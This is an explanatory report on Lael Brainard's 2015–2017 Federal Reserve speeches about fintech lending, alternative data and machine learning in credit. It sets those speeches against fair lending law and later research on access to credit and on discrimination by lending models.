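# Lael Brainard's 2016–2017 fintech speeches on alternative data, machine learning and credit

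## The speeches and the credit terms they rely on

Lael Brainard is an American economist who sat on the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System, the US central bank, from 2014 to 2023. Between September 2015 and November 2017 she gave four speeches on fintech, meaning financial services that banks or other firms deliver or redesign through new digital technology, and a Federal Reserve journal published an interview with her on the same subject. Much of what she said concerned credit. New lenders were judging applicants on information that no credit report contains, and software was doing most of the underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend and on what terms. Brainard thought this might help people and small businesses who could not borrow, or could borrow only at high cost, but that it might also leave them worse off.

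### What the Federal Reserve could do about it

The Fed supervised bank holding companies and state-chartered banks that had joined the Federal Reserve System. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised national banks, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote most of the rules on consumer credit. The Fed did not ordinarily supervise online lenders without a bank charter.

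Most of these lenders, however, relied on banks to originate their loans and often to fund them, according to *Fintech for the Consumer Market*, an overview in Consumer Compliance Outlook, the Federal Reserve's journal on consumer law. This gave the Fed indirect power over the lenders, because it could hold a bank responsible for its partner's conduct. The Bank Service Company Act also let federal banking agencies examine certain services that an outside firm performed for a bank as if the bank performed them itself, according to the journal's table of relevant statutes, *Laws, Regulations, and Supervisory Guidance* (2016). Brainard (2016) said in *The opportunities and challenges of fintech* that the consumer laws covering banks' products generally cover nonbank fintech firms as well.

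None of her speeches made policy. In notes to the December 2016 and November 2017 texts, she said the remarks were her own views and not necessarily the Board's. The September 2015 and April 2017 texts have no such note, but they carry no more authority. In all four, she sometimes uses "we" to report work under way at the Fed and sometimes to give only her opinion as a governor, so it helps to check which before quoting a line as the Fed's position.

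### The texts in order

On 30 September 2015, Brainard gave the speech *Community Banks, Small Business Credit, and Online Lending* (2015) at a community banking research conference at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. She asked whether online lenders would take small-business lending away from community banks or end up working with them. Large banks' share of banks' outstanding business loans under $100,000 had risen from 42 percent in 2005 to 67 percent in 2015. Brainard attributed this to economies of scale in lending by credit score, since loans that small don't earn enough to cover the cost of a traditional review. Online lenders automated more of the process and used more kinds of data. They made about $12 billion of loans in 2014, including about $5 billion to small businesses.

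The speech of 2 December 2016 opened the Board's Conference on Financial Innovation in Washington. It is the broadest of the four, covering payments, savings apps, credit, compliance software and the approach regulators should take. Brainard discussed nontraditional data in one paragraph of six sentences. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Forms Fintech Working Group* (2016) led with the Fed's new internal group and mentioned such data further down, as one of several concerns.

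All six sentences appear again, word for word, in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Perspectives on Fintech* (2016), the interview that led the journal's special fintech issue. The interview was published after the speech, by at least a week and probably by more than a month, although its web page is dated 1 September 2016. That date cannot be right, because another article in the issue, *Fintech: Balancing the Promise and Risks of Innovation*, cites an announcement of 2 December 2016 and ends with a memorial to its author, Teresa Curran, who died that November. The issue's regulatory digest, *News from Washington*, also covers events of early December. Orrick's *New Edition of Consumer Compliance Outlook Published by Philadelphia Fed* (2016) recorded that on 9 December the journal's latest edition was still a different one, on remittances and community reinvestment. The credit union association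 NAFCU, in *Consumer Compliance Outlook* (2017), described the fintech issue as "now available" on 13 January, and the law firm Venable, in *FinTech Compliance Resources and Policy Perspectives* (2017), gave January as its month of release. The publication dates do not show which of the two texts Brainard or her staff drafted first.

The six sentences are worded identically in the interview and the speech, but their context differs. In the interview, they begin "For example" and come straight after a warning that some products might produce "the digital equivalent of redlining", so nontraditional data illustrate how fintech could shut communities out. In the speech, a paragraph on compliance software separates them from the redlining warning, and the "For example" belongs to a new passage about risks that firms must control. The interview therefore links alternative data to redlining more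 closely than Brainard did in the speech. It also leaves out the speech's next paragraph, on who owns consumers' data and whether consumers can check it for errors.

Brainard gave two more speeches in 2017. On 28 April, she gave *Where Do Banks Fit in the Fintech Stack?* (2017) at a consumer finance conference of Northwestern University's Kellogg School. A "stack" is the set of layered software and services on which an app depends, and she argued that nearly every fintech stack includes a bank. On 16 November, she gave *Where Do Consumers Fit in the Fintech Stack?* (2017) at a University of Michigan conference in Ann Arbor. This speech is mainly about financial advice apps and discusses machine learning and artificial intelligence in relation to them.

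### Credit scores and the people without them

Brainard took for granted that her listeners knew how ordinary credit scoring works. A traditional credit score is a number that ranks borrowers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. Lenders send regular records of their customers' accounts to three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Each bureau keeps a file for each person with the accounts, limits, balances, late payments and recent applications for credit. A scoring company takes a large sample of old files, looks at which borrowers later missed payments by 90 days or more, and estimates how strongly each item in the file went with that outcome. In its textbook form the model is

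ln(odds of repaying) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is an item from the file, such as the share of card limits in use, and each b is the weight that past data give it. The company then rescales the result. The best-known score, FICO, runs from 300 to 850, and its maker publishes rough weights: 35 percent for payment history, 30 for amounts owed, 15 for the length of the history, and 10 each for new credit and for the mix of credit types. Income and savings play no part, because credit reports do not contain them.

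A formula of this kind needs a credit history. FICO's standard score requires at least one account that is six months old and at least one that a lender has reported within the past six months. A young adult who has never had a credit card, or a recent immigrant whose borrowing record is in another country, may have no file. Someone who cleared all their debts years ago may have a file too stale to score. Paying rent and utility bills on time often does not help, since landlords and utilities have mostly not reported on-time payments to the credit bureaus. A lender whose software begins with the score may well reject applicants who have no score along with those who have a bad one.

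Alternative data are any information outside a traditional credit report that a lender uses to judge a borrower. Brainard usually called them "nontraditional data", and her examples changed with the audience. For small businesses, in 2015, she listed records of online banking, accounting, bookkeeping, credit card sales, shipping and suppliers, along with social media. In December 2016, speaking mostly of consumers, she named only the applicant's level of education and use of social media. A degree is at best indirect evidence of how someone handles money, which a year of bank deposits and withdrawals records directly. Data like her two consumer examples are the hardest to connect with repayment, so her doubts about nontraditional data in that speech do not automatically apply to bank account records.

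### The legal terms

Most US fair lending law comes from two federal statutes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all types of credit and forbids discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. The Fair Housing Act covers housing, including home loans.

Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender does this if it asks women for more paperwork than men with the same finances, or if it deliberately achieves the same result with a proxy, a variable correlated with the characteristic. Disparate impact is the harm that a rule neutral on its face does to a protected group without sufficient justification, even if the lender didn't intend it. For example, a bank that makes no home loans under a set amount applies the same rule to everybody, but the rule may exclude far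 more minority applicants, whose homes cost less on average. The bank then has to show a genuine business need, and it can still lose if another policy would have met that need with less harm.

In 2016, a table of laws in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook described the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Supreme Court had accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in June 2015, but it had never ruled on them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. That September, Brainard told banks to make sure that using nontraditional data in a lending algorithm did not lead to disparate treatment or disparate impact. In her December 2016 speech she used neither term, but said that data might be correlated with protected characteristics and might end in "unfairly disadvantaging some groups of consumers". That sounds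 like disparate impact, though she did not specify a legal category.

An adverse action notice is the statement of reasons that a lender must give to a person it refuses credit or offers worse terms. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell applicants what they decided, normally within 30 days of a complete application, and either to give the specific main reasons for a refusal or to tell applicants that they may ask for them. When the refusal or higher price is based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau, disclose any score it used, and tell the person how to dispute mistakes. Lenders can identify the reasons fairly easily with a traditional score, because each item in the formula has a known weight. A typical reason is "balances too high relative to credit limits", which the applicant can do something about.

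### How bank data reach a lender or an app

Bank account records are perhaps the alternative data most obviously relevant to repayment, and banks hold them. The Kansas City Fed notes in *Open Banking* that access to these records supports lending based on a customer's cash flow, among other uses. In April 2017 Brainard described three ways the records leave the banks.

Some large banks were building application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of rules that let one program request data from another. An outside developer registers, accepts the bank's terms, and receives data under conditions the bank controls. Building an API costs money, and many banks ran on decades-old mainframe systems that had been combined through successive mergers.

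Other banks signed agreements with data aggregators, companies that collect consumers' account data and supply them to app developers and lenders. Aggregators appeal to developers, who can build for two or three of them instead of some 15,000 banks and other sources. One large aggregator reported that about 70 percent of its data came through feeds agreed with financial institutions. Some of these agreements were narrow, so a bank might share account balances but not the fees it charged.

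A third group of banks gave no permission, but aggregators could often take the data anyway through screen scraping. The customer gives the aggregator an online banking username and password, and the aggregator's software logs in as the customer and copies what it finds. The customer may not realize this. In her review of apps that November, Brainard found login screens that showed the bank's logo but sent the password to an aggregator, which might store it and keep using it. It was unclear whether deleting the app stopped the collection. Where banks and aggregators had an agreement, a digital token could replace the password. Some banks said that aggregators accounted for as much as 20 to 40 percent of their online logins, and that they had trouble telling these logins from a cyberattack. Brainard gave no source for that figure, and the banks had an interest in reporting a high one.

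In her April speech, Brainard weighed security against competition. A store of passwords is a target for hackers, and a breach at one aggregator could expose customers of thousands of banks. A bank that has no contract with the scraper cannot inspect its security, and it may be unclear who pays if money goes missing. One personal finance app capped its liability to each user at $100. But a bank that controls access to customer data can also use that control against rivals. Fintech firms feared this, and some consumer groups wanted common, public standards for vetting outside firms, with customers deciding which data to share. Many small banks could not afford an API or the lawyers to negotiate agreements, so their customers might be able to use the apps they liked only through scraping, the method that drew the most complaints about security.

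Brainard did not choose among the routes. She pointed to the European Union, where a new directive would require banks to give licensed firms access to payment accounts without a contract, and would require those firms to hold capital and insurance. She said most of these safeguards were not readily available to American regulators. She suggested only reviewing the guidance on how banks manage vendors and assessing from time to time how the Bank Service Company Act might apply. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *FRB Governor Indicates Data Aggregators Could Impact Bank Safety & Soundness* (2017), read this as a sign that banks' dealings with aggregators might warrant Fed oversight, which is a firmer conclusion than her wording supports.

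The United States had still not settled its rules on consumer data access in August 2026. The CFPB was then moving to lift its ban on banks charging outside firms for the data, PYMNTS reported in *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). Experts expected either the banks or the fintech firms to sue, depending on the fees the new rule allowed, Berry reported in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026).

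## The case that new data and automation widen access to credit

Brainard's argument that fintech could widen access to credit takes up two sentences of the December 2016 speech, the first about cost and the second about information. Step by step, Brainard argued that:

1. Online platforms reduce the cost of processing and underwriting a loan.
2. Lower costs may let lenders offer smaller loans to households and small businesses than they could before.
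3. Broader data may let lenders judge more accurately who will repay.
4. Some people and firms who could not otherwise borrow would then get credit, and get it responsibly.

Brainard assumed the first step of the argument and hedged the next two with "may". She applied the conclusion only to "some individuals and firms" and didn't estimate how many. In her later paragraph on nontraditional data, she used "may" five times in six sentences, once about the benefit and four times about the risks.

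Brainard's only examples were partnerships between online lenders and community development financial institutions, which lend in places that banks serve poorly. In one, LendingClub and a Californian partner planned to lend $10 million to 400 small businesses, an average of $25,000 each. The partnerships had only been announced, and she had no results to report.

### What cheaper processing changes

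Suppose a lender spends $200 to make a loan of any size. That is 2 percent of a $10,000 loan and 20 percent of a $1,000 loan. If software cuts the cost to $50, it falls to 5 percent of the small loan, a saving of 15 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points on the large loan.

A loan is worth making when

income from the loan > processing cost + cost of funds + expected loss from default

Automation lowers the cost of processing a loan, and better data improve the lender's estimate of the expected loss. The two are linked, because automation can make it affordable to check bank statements and income for small loans, as lenders have long done for mortgages and large business loans.

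According to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025), an article by its staff, a $500 loan repaid in three installments earns the lender $30.30 at 36 percent annual interest and $20.13 at 24 percent. At the hypothetical cost of $50 per loan, the lender would lose money even if every borrower repaid, so automation has to bring the cost down much further. *Alternative Data* reports that banks have begun using automated models for such loans since 2019, but does not give the number of loans they have made.

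Lower costs for lenders need not mean lower prices for borrowers. Brainard (2018) made this point herself in *FinTech and the Search for Full Stack Financial Inclusion*, a speech she gave in Boston that October. She cited New York Fed research showing that fintech lenders processed mortgages about 20 percent faster than others, and an Atlanta Fed analysis that found automated platforms cheaper to run than payday loan shops. Neither covered what borrowers paid. The Atlanta comparison was also loose, because it compared the shops with savings tools from the Chinese company Alibaba.

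In 2015 Brainard told community bankers that online lenders tended to charge small businesses more than banks did, and that some owners accepted this to get a quick decision. But for someone no bank will lend to, the relevant comparison is with other available credit, such as a two-week payday loan, which costs nearly 400 percent a year. A loan at 36 percent would be a large improvement for anyone who can repay it.

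### How many people have no score

In her January 2021 speech *Supporting Responsible Use of AI and Equitable Outcomes in Financial Services*, Brainard (2021) cited figures for how many people broader data might help. About 26 million Americans were "credit invisible", with no credit record, and another 19.4 million had too little recent data for a score. Both figures are for December 2010 and come from a 2015 CFPB report.

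The CFPB has since corrected these estimates. Kambara and Luce (2025) explained in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* that the original data left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the 2015 report counted many people with files as having none. A smaller correction raised the number of people counted as having no credit record, because files that showed only a lender's inquiry no longer qualified as records.

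| | No credit record | Record but no score | Total without a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, as published in 2015 | 26 million | 19.4 million | about 45 million |
| 2010, corrected in 2025 | 13.5 million | 29.7 million | about 43 million |
| 2020 | 7 million | about 25 million | about 32 million |

The old total was nearly right, but its breakdown was badly wrong. By 2020, about one in eight adults had no credit score. In 2021, Brainard could not have known about the error, though her figures were already ten years old.

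The correction matters to her argument because most of the missing files held only collections or closed accounts. Someone whose only entry is an unpaid bill is a less promising borrower than someone with no entries, so the number of people without scores is a poor measure of how many good borrowers lenders overlook.

Lenders may also misjudge people who do have scores. Federal Reserve staff put 63 million adults in the subprime group, which they define as people with scores below 620. Some of these people rarely default, and researchers call those who also have short credit histories "invisible primes".

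Bank account records can help only people with bank accounts. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the nonprofit research group FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) estimated that lenders could use such records to score between 18 million and 40 million people who lack robust credit histories. For the upper figure, they assumed that 80 percent of 50 million people without scores have usable accounts. The 50 million is based on the CFPB's uncorrected shares for 2010, although the same study reports the correction. With the newer estimate of 32 million, the upper figure would be about 26 million.

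### Why more lending was not enough

Brainard did not consider more lending a success in itself. In December 2016 she said it would be "a lost opportunity" if some fintech products merely became a way to sell high-cost loans to underserved people. Both of her mechanisms could help a lender do this, since cheap processing makes small, expensive loans profitable and detailed data can help find people who will accept them.

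Brainard drew a comparison with the "exotic" mortgages sold before the 2008 financial crisis, such as loans with low early payments that later jumped. Lenders had designed them for a few unusual borrowers, but increasingly marketed them to low- and moderate-income families who could not keep up the payments. Loan counts at the time would have shown access improving. Borrowers have less at stake in a small personal loan than in a mortgage, but the comparison shows why a count of approvals isn't enough to tell whether borrowers benefit.

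She also warned firms to watch for losses on loans made through fintech platforms, which had "not been tested over an economic cycle". The industry had grown mostly since the financial crisis, so its repayment data came largely from good years. A model trained on that data can rate some borrowers as safe who can repay only while they have jobs. She repeated the caution in 2021, and Federal Reserve staff wrote in 2025 that many alternative-data models still had not been through a full cycle.

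Brainard suggested asking "whether a product's success depends on consumers making ill-informed choices". If it does, or if the product otherwise gives consumers too little value, she said, people will not see it as responsible and it may not last.

The test is harder to apply than it looks, because a regulator would need to know what borrowers expected, and repayment records do not show that. Payday loans are an obvious case, though Brainard did not apply the test to them. In her 2018 speech she cited CFPB findings that borrowers rolled over 80 percent of payday loans or followed them with another within 14 days, and that half of all the loans were in sequences of at least ten. If borrowers expect to be clear of the debt in two weeks, the lender's income depends on their mistake. It does not if they foresee the whole sequence and borrow anyway, although the loan may still be a bad one.

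### The lending record in 2018

In October 2018 Brainard said it was unclear how much fintech lending was making a real difference to financial inclusion. She noted that fintech lenders' share of US personal loans had grown from 1 percent in 2010 to nearly a third by mid-2017. But according to the credit bureau TransUnion, only about 10 percent of their loans went to subprime borrowers, compared with 14 percent across the personal loan market. By the end of 2016, 59 percent went to near-prime and prime borrowers.

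Ten percent is still a lot of loans for a business that had grown from almost nothing, and TransUnion sorted borrowers by credit score, the accuracy of which is in question. Even so, the figures suggest that fintech lenders did not grow mainly by finding people whom banks had turned away.

Brainard had also become less willing to treat access to credit as the goal. In the 2018 speech, she said credit is useful only if people can repay it in good time and steady their finances. She cited a study of low- and moderate-income families whose income was at least 25 percent above or below its average in five months of the year. A loan can help such a family through a bad month, but it cannot help for long if expenses exceed income every month.

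### The LendingClub study

Julapa Jagtiani of the Philadelphia Fed and Catharine Lemieux of the Chicago Fed studied individual borrowers at LendingClub, the largest fintech lender for personal loans, in *The Roles of Alternative Data and Machine Learning in Fintech Lending* (2018). Most of their analysis used 725,800 loans from 2010 to 2015 that borrowers said they would use to pay off credit cards or consolidate debts. They compared these with 53,186 credit card accounts that large banks had opened in 2014 and 2015 and on which customers carried a balance.

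LendingClub gave each borrower a grade from A to G. The correlation between these grades and FICO scores fell from about 80 percent in 2007 to about 35 percent by 2015. In 2015, 8 percent of A-grade loans and 28 percent of B-grade loans went to people with scores below 680.

The grades also predicted who would fall behind. Among borrowers with scores below 680, fewer than 5 percent of those with an A were at least 60 days late within two years, compared with more than 35 percent of those with a G. The grades alone predicted late payment better than FICO scores combined with income, debt, employment and local economic conditions. This is good evidence that a lender can distinguish levels of risk among borrowers with similar credit scores.

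LendingClub loans were also cheaper than card debt. For borrowers with credit scores of 660 to 679, a three-year LendingClub loan cost about 12.1 percentage points more than a US Treasury security of the same length, while card debt cost 20.2 points more. Including LendingClub's fees would add roughly 1 to 2.5 points to its figure, leaving a gap of more than 5 points.

The study is weaker evidence that anyone gained access to credit. Jagtiani and Lemieux called scores below 680 subprime, but the lowest band in their price comparison starts at 660, which Federal Reserve staff now treat as the bottom of the prime range. That comparison covers about 550,000 loans, nearly all of the sample's loans from 2014 and 2015. So every borrower in those years had a score, and almost none had one that the Federal Reserve would call subprime. Many of them got a cheaper loan, but they already had debts to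 refinance, so someone had lent to them before.

The results also do not isolate the effect of alternative data. Jagtiani and Lemieux did not know exactly which data LendingClub used, and inferred a growing role for nontraditional sources from the falling correlation. LendingClub could have caused some of that fall by weighting ordinary credit bureau records differently than FICO does.

They left open whether the loans led people to borrow too much, and the research they reviewed is mixed. Chava and Paradkar found that LendingClub customers first paid down their credit cards, then received more credit from their banks within three quarters and defaulted on cards more often. Subprime borrowers fared worst. This result is close to what Brainard feared. Other evidence suggests that losing access to these loans can also hurt borrowers. Danisewicz and Elard found that personal bankruptcies rose,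 especially among low-income households, after a court ruling reduced this kind of lending.

### Later tests of alternative data

The strongest evidence for wider approval comes from a lender that used education and employment records. In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) compared a large fintech platform's decisions with those a "traditional model" would have made for the same applicants. Applicants would have been 70 percent more likely to be rejected under the traditional model, and those with low credit scores would have paid higher rates. The journal version of *Invisible Primes* reports that the platform approved 15 to 30 percent of the low-score applicants whom traditional models rejected. People with short credit histories, low scores and little risk of default gained most, mainly from the additional data and less from the more sophisticated modeling.

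In 2016, Brainard doubted that a link between education and creditworthiness had been established. These results suggest that a statistical link can exist, though whether using it is fair is a separate question. One reason for caution is that the platform is anonymous, but slides by Di Maggio and colleagues list Carmichael as working for Upstart, a fintech lender. Another is that applicants the comparison model rejects might still have found loans elsewhere, so the approvals may not all be new access.

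A large comparison published in 2025 found that bank account records had only a small effect. Zhao and Cochran started with 750,266 loans and other credit accounts that consumers opened between April 2018 and March 2019, and linked the borrowers' credit bureau files to their bank records. They built some models with logistic regression, the standard method behind credit scores, and others with machine learning, in which software derives its own prediction rule from data. Then they simulated which borrowers a cautious lender, with a risk cutoff of 3 percent, would approve.

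| Percent approved | Standard model, bureau data | Standard model, bank data added | Machine learning, bureau data | Machine learning, bank data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 65.2 | 65.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| Low to moderate income | 40.3 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
| Middle to upper income | 69.9 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
| Recent serious credit problems | 8.5 | 9.6 | 13.1 | 15.0 |

Adding bank data raised approvals by about half a percentage point. When the starting model used a credit score instead of full bureau data, the gain was 0.4 to 1.0 points. Machine learning, which Brainard's December 2016 speech did not mention, raised approvals by 2.5 points using ordinary bureau data.

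Bank data reduced approvals for people with low to moderate incomes. Zhao and Cochran point out that fewer of those approved went on to default, which is a benefit by Brainard's standard. In the standard model, the share of later defaulters who were approved fell from 6.7 to 5.6 percent. But defaulters are a minority. If, for illustration, one in ten of these borrowers defaulted, the bank data would remove about 18 approvals per 1,000 people on balance. About one of those would have gone to a defaulter and the rest to people who repaid, as one would expect with such a strict cutoff.

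The sample also limits what these results can show about access. Everyone in it had recently obtained credit, and Zhao and Cochran excluded the few people without a score, the group Brainard thought nontraditional data might help most. The sample leaned toward people with prime scores and higher incomes. Zhao and Cochran believe bank data would have helped more in a broader sample, but they could not confirm this. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, both large consumer lenders, supported the work.

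Researchers also disagree about how much machine learning can improve credit assessments using the same data. Zhao and Cochran's review of earlier studies reports that Blattner and Nelson found only modest gains, because the files of low-income and minority borrowers contained too little reliable information. Albanesi and Vamossy found larger gains, with more favorable risk estimates for young and low-income people. If Blattner and Nelson are right, Brainard had good reason to emphasize broader data, but someone still has to show that a particular source supplies the missing information.

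The evidence on bank records is more encouraging for small businesses. In *Sharpening the Focus*, Howell and Matsumoto (2025) worked with FinRegLab to study more than 38,000 loans by two fintech lenders. FinRegLab (2025) announced that cash-flow data helped lenders judge risk more accurately, particularly for young firms and those short of money, which often have little else to show a lender. More accurate judgments can also lead a lender to refuse some firms it would previously have accepted, so the gain in accuracy does not by itself show how many more firms could borrow.

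## When alternative data could discriminate

A lender can judge risk accurately on average and still turn away one group far more often than another. Brainard raised this problem in September 2015, when she told community banks buying consumer loans from online lenders to examine how those lenders had assessed borrowers. If the lenders' algorithms used nontraditional data, she said, it would be important to ensure this did not "lead to disparate treatment or have a disparate impact on a prohibited basis", meaning a protected characteristic such as race or sex.

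Brainard put this duty on the bank, even though the online lender had chosen the data. In a footnote she added that a bank might also discriminate in choosing which customers to refer to an online partner. If it sent Black shop owners to a more expensive lender and lent directly to white owners with the same finances, that would be disparate treatment, even if the partner's software was fair.

### Two questions in one warning

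In December 2016 Brainard explained in more detail how the harm could arise. She said that data such as education level and social media use might lack a "broadly agreed upon or empirically established nexus with creditworthiness" and might also be correlated with protected characteristics. A variable can therefore be assessed on whether it helps predict who will repay and whether it differs between protected groups.

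Whether data help predict repayment and whether they differ by group are separate questions. Income helps predict repayment and differs by race on average, yet lenders use it routinely and lawfully. The last digit of a phone number neither helps predict repayment nor differs by race, so a lender that relied on it would lose money without singling out any group. Data that differ by group but do not help predict repayment are the hardest to defend.

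A link can also be "established" without being "agreed upon", because a lender with enough repayment records can establish one that few outsiders would accept as a fair reason to refuse a loan. Brainard said that firms needed to review such data carefully where it might unfairly disadvantage some groups, to make sure their use of it was legal, but she did not propose banning it.

Education level is plausibly linked to repayment, because graduates earn more on average and are less often unemployed. Education level also differs by race. According to the Census Bureau, 36.2 percent of non-Hispanic white adults aged 25 and over had a bachelor's degree in 2015, compared with 22.5 percent of Black adults and 15.5 percent of Hispanic adults.

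"Social media usage" is a vaguer term that could mean how often people post, what they write or whom they know. In *Keeping Fintech Fair* (2017), Evans, the Federal Reserve Board's special counsel for fair lending, cited a report that some lenders considered whether an applicant's online network included people with poor credit histories. Friends often live near each other, so a measure like this could count against someone from a poor, segregated neighborhood who had never missed a payment. Evans was less worried about a small firm's online reviews, which she thought lenders might see as an extension of what loan officers already looked at.

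Brainard also warned that some fintech products might result in "the digital equivalent of redlining", but she didn't define the phrase. In the original redlining, lenders refused to lend in whole neighborhoods, many of them Black, regardless of residents' finances. Software can have the same effect without a map, and it can do so before anyone applies for credit.

Most of Evans's examples of this involve marketing. The Justice Department and the CFPB took action against a lender that left customers who preferred Spanish out of credit card promotions, even if they qualified. Outside lending, Amazon's first same-day delivery service excluded many minority neighborhoods. People who never see an offer can't complain about being refused, and they don't appear in the lender's repayment data.

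### A lender that favors one type of college

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 90 percent of each group would repay. The lender approves only applicants who attended a certain type of college, which 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B did. It makes 600 loans to group A and 300 to group B.

If attendance has no link with repayment, one in ten of these borrowers defaults, the same rate as if the lender had chosen 900 applicants at random. Under the rule, applicants in group B are half as likely to get a loan as those in group A, and the lender gains nothing, so it could not defend the rule as a business need. The table also shows what happens if attendance does predict repayment. "Reliable" applicants are those who would have repaid.

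| Does attendance predict repayment? | Group A: repay if attended / if not | Group B: repay if attended / if not | Reliable applicants refused, group A | Reliable applicants refused, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 360 of 900 (40%) | 630 of 900 (70%) |
| Yes, equally in both groups | 95% / 85% | 95% / 85% | 340 of 910 (37%) | 595 of 880 (68%) |
| Yes, but only in group A | 95% / 82.5% | 90% / 90% | 330 of 900 (37%) | 630 of 900 (70%) |

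When attendance predicts repayment equally well in both groups, about 45 of the lender's 900 borrowers default, compared with about 95 if it had chosen them at random. That gives the lender a business reason for the rule, so the legal question becomes whether another method would have worked about as well with less harm. Bank records, for instance, might identify many of the 595 reliable people in group B whom the lender refused.

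It also becomes harder to judge whether the rule is fair. Group B repays only 3 percentage points less often than group A but receives half as many loans. If fewer of its members attended because these colleges once turned their parents away, an accurate rule disadvantages them a second time for that exclusion. But if attendance were ignored, more of the loans would default, which hurts borrowers as well as lenders.

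If attendance predicts repayment only in group A, the overall figures are misleading. Across all 2,000 applicants, 93 percent of those who attended and 87 percent of those who did not would repay, so the lender's test would appear to confirm the link. The lender would have to check the groups separately to find that attendance does not predict repayment in group B.

### Evans's questions for lenders

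Evans's article offered nonbinding guidance that turned concerns like Brainard's into questions for lenders to ask while designing a product. In her view, the more speculative a variable's link with creditworthiness, the greater the fair lending risk. A small firm's financial records are a more detailed version of what lenders have long used, whereas an applicant's choice of school is at best a sign of future income. She also warned that variables that look harmless separately can closely track race in combination, so testing them one at a time isn't enough.

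A lender should then ask whether the data are accurate and cover the kinds of people it will judge. Consumers had complained that credit reports listed medical debts they had already paid or showed the wrong amounts, and FICO and its competitor VantageScore reduced the weight of such debts. The link between the data and credit risk also has to last, and a score based on social media may stop working when people's online habits change. A variable that is good at detecting fraud may be a poor basis for setting an interest rate, so the lender has to test it for each use.

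Perhaps Evans's most practical suggestion was that lenders use alternative data only to give a second chance to applicants they would otherwise refuse. Some low-income households in cold states fall behind on utility bills in winter and catch up later, so adding those bills to everyone's score could hurt people it was supposed to help. Using the data only for second chances can reduce that risk. FICO did this with its XD score, which it applied only to people with too little credit history for a standard score.

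Using alternative data only to give rejected applicants a second chance takes no approvals away, but it can widen the gap between groups. In the college example, a lender that used attendance this way might approve twice as many rejected applicants from group A as from the other group. Evans noted that such algorithms still have to comply with fair lending law.

### Education data in actual loans

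Upstart, a fintech lender, became the main test case because it considered applicants' education along with income and credit history. In September 2017 the CFPB's staff gave it a no-action letter, saying they did not currently plan to bring a case against it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. As Evans pointed out, the letter did not endorse any variable, and it required Upstart to report regularly on its lending and compliance.

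In 2019 the CFPB published the results of a comparison Upstart had run between its own model and a traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants, at annual rates 16 percent lower on average. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. The CFPB did not replicate the comparison.

These figures suggest that models using education data don't simply shut minority applicants out. But similar percentage gains can widen the gap in approval rates between groups. If approval rates of 40 percent in one group and 20 percent in another both rise by a quarter, they reach 50 and 25 percent, and the gap grows from 20 points to 25. A lender's model can also improve on a traditional one and still do more harm than another model the lender could have built.

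In *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested Upstart's prices using hypothetical applicants who differed only in the college they had attended. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard University, which is historically Black, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University, and a graduate of New Mexico State University, which has a large Hispanic enrollment, would have paid about $1,700 more. The college therefore affected the price, but a comparison of three colleges cannot show how Black or Hispanic borrowers fared overall, or whether the higher prices matched higher losses.

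Upstart, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then agreed on an outside monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. This finding covered the whole model, so it does not show how much education data contributed to the gap. The monitor also identified an alternative model that it thought would narrow the gap, but Upstart objected on grounds of accuracy. The law had never made clear how much accuracy a lender must give up for a less harmful model, and the disagreement was unresolved when the monitor published its final report in March 2024.

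In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over a cruder use of education data. She alleged that Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. A college's default rate describes other people's behavior, much like a score based on an applicant's friends. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

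### Does prediction narrow gaps or preserve them?

Predictive data looks best when compared with what it replaces. Evans recalled that the Fed had referred many banks to the Justice Department because employees with discretion over prices charged minority borrowers more than others with similar qualifications. Software can apply the same standard to everyone. More data may also help most with borrowers whom ordinary scores assess poorly, as Di Maggio and colleagues found for "invisible primes". And if a lender cannot use an accurate predictor, its reliable customers pay more to cover other people's defaults.

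*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler, Snitkof and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. It examines the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's pandemic loans for small businesses. Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, and banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their own processing. However, lenders in the program carried no credit risk, so they had little reason to predict repayment. The study is therefore stronger evidence for automation than for alternative data.

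Automation has not reliably equalized prices either. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers paid higher rates than others who posed the same risk to the lender. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at fintech lenders as at other lenders, though it was smaller on some government-insured loans.

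The opposing argument is that even accurate predictions can prolong the effects of past discrimination. Discrimination in housing and work still affects who has savings. A model that correctly identifies people without savings as risky gives lenders a reason to charge them more, and the higher payments make default more likely. Applicants who are refused a loan can't show that they would have repaid it.

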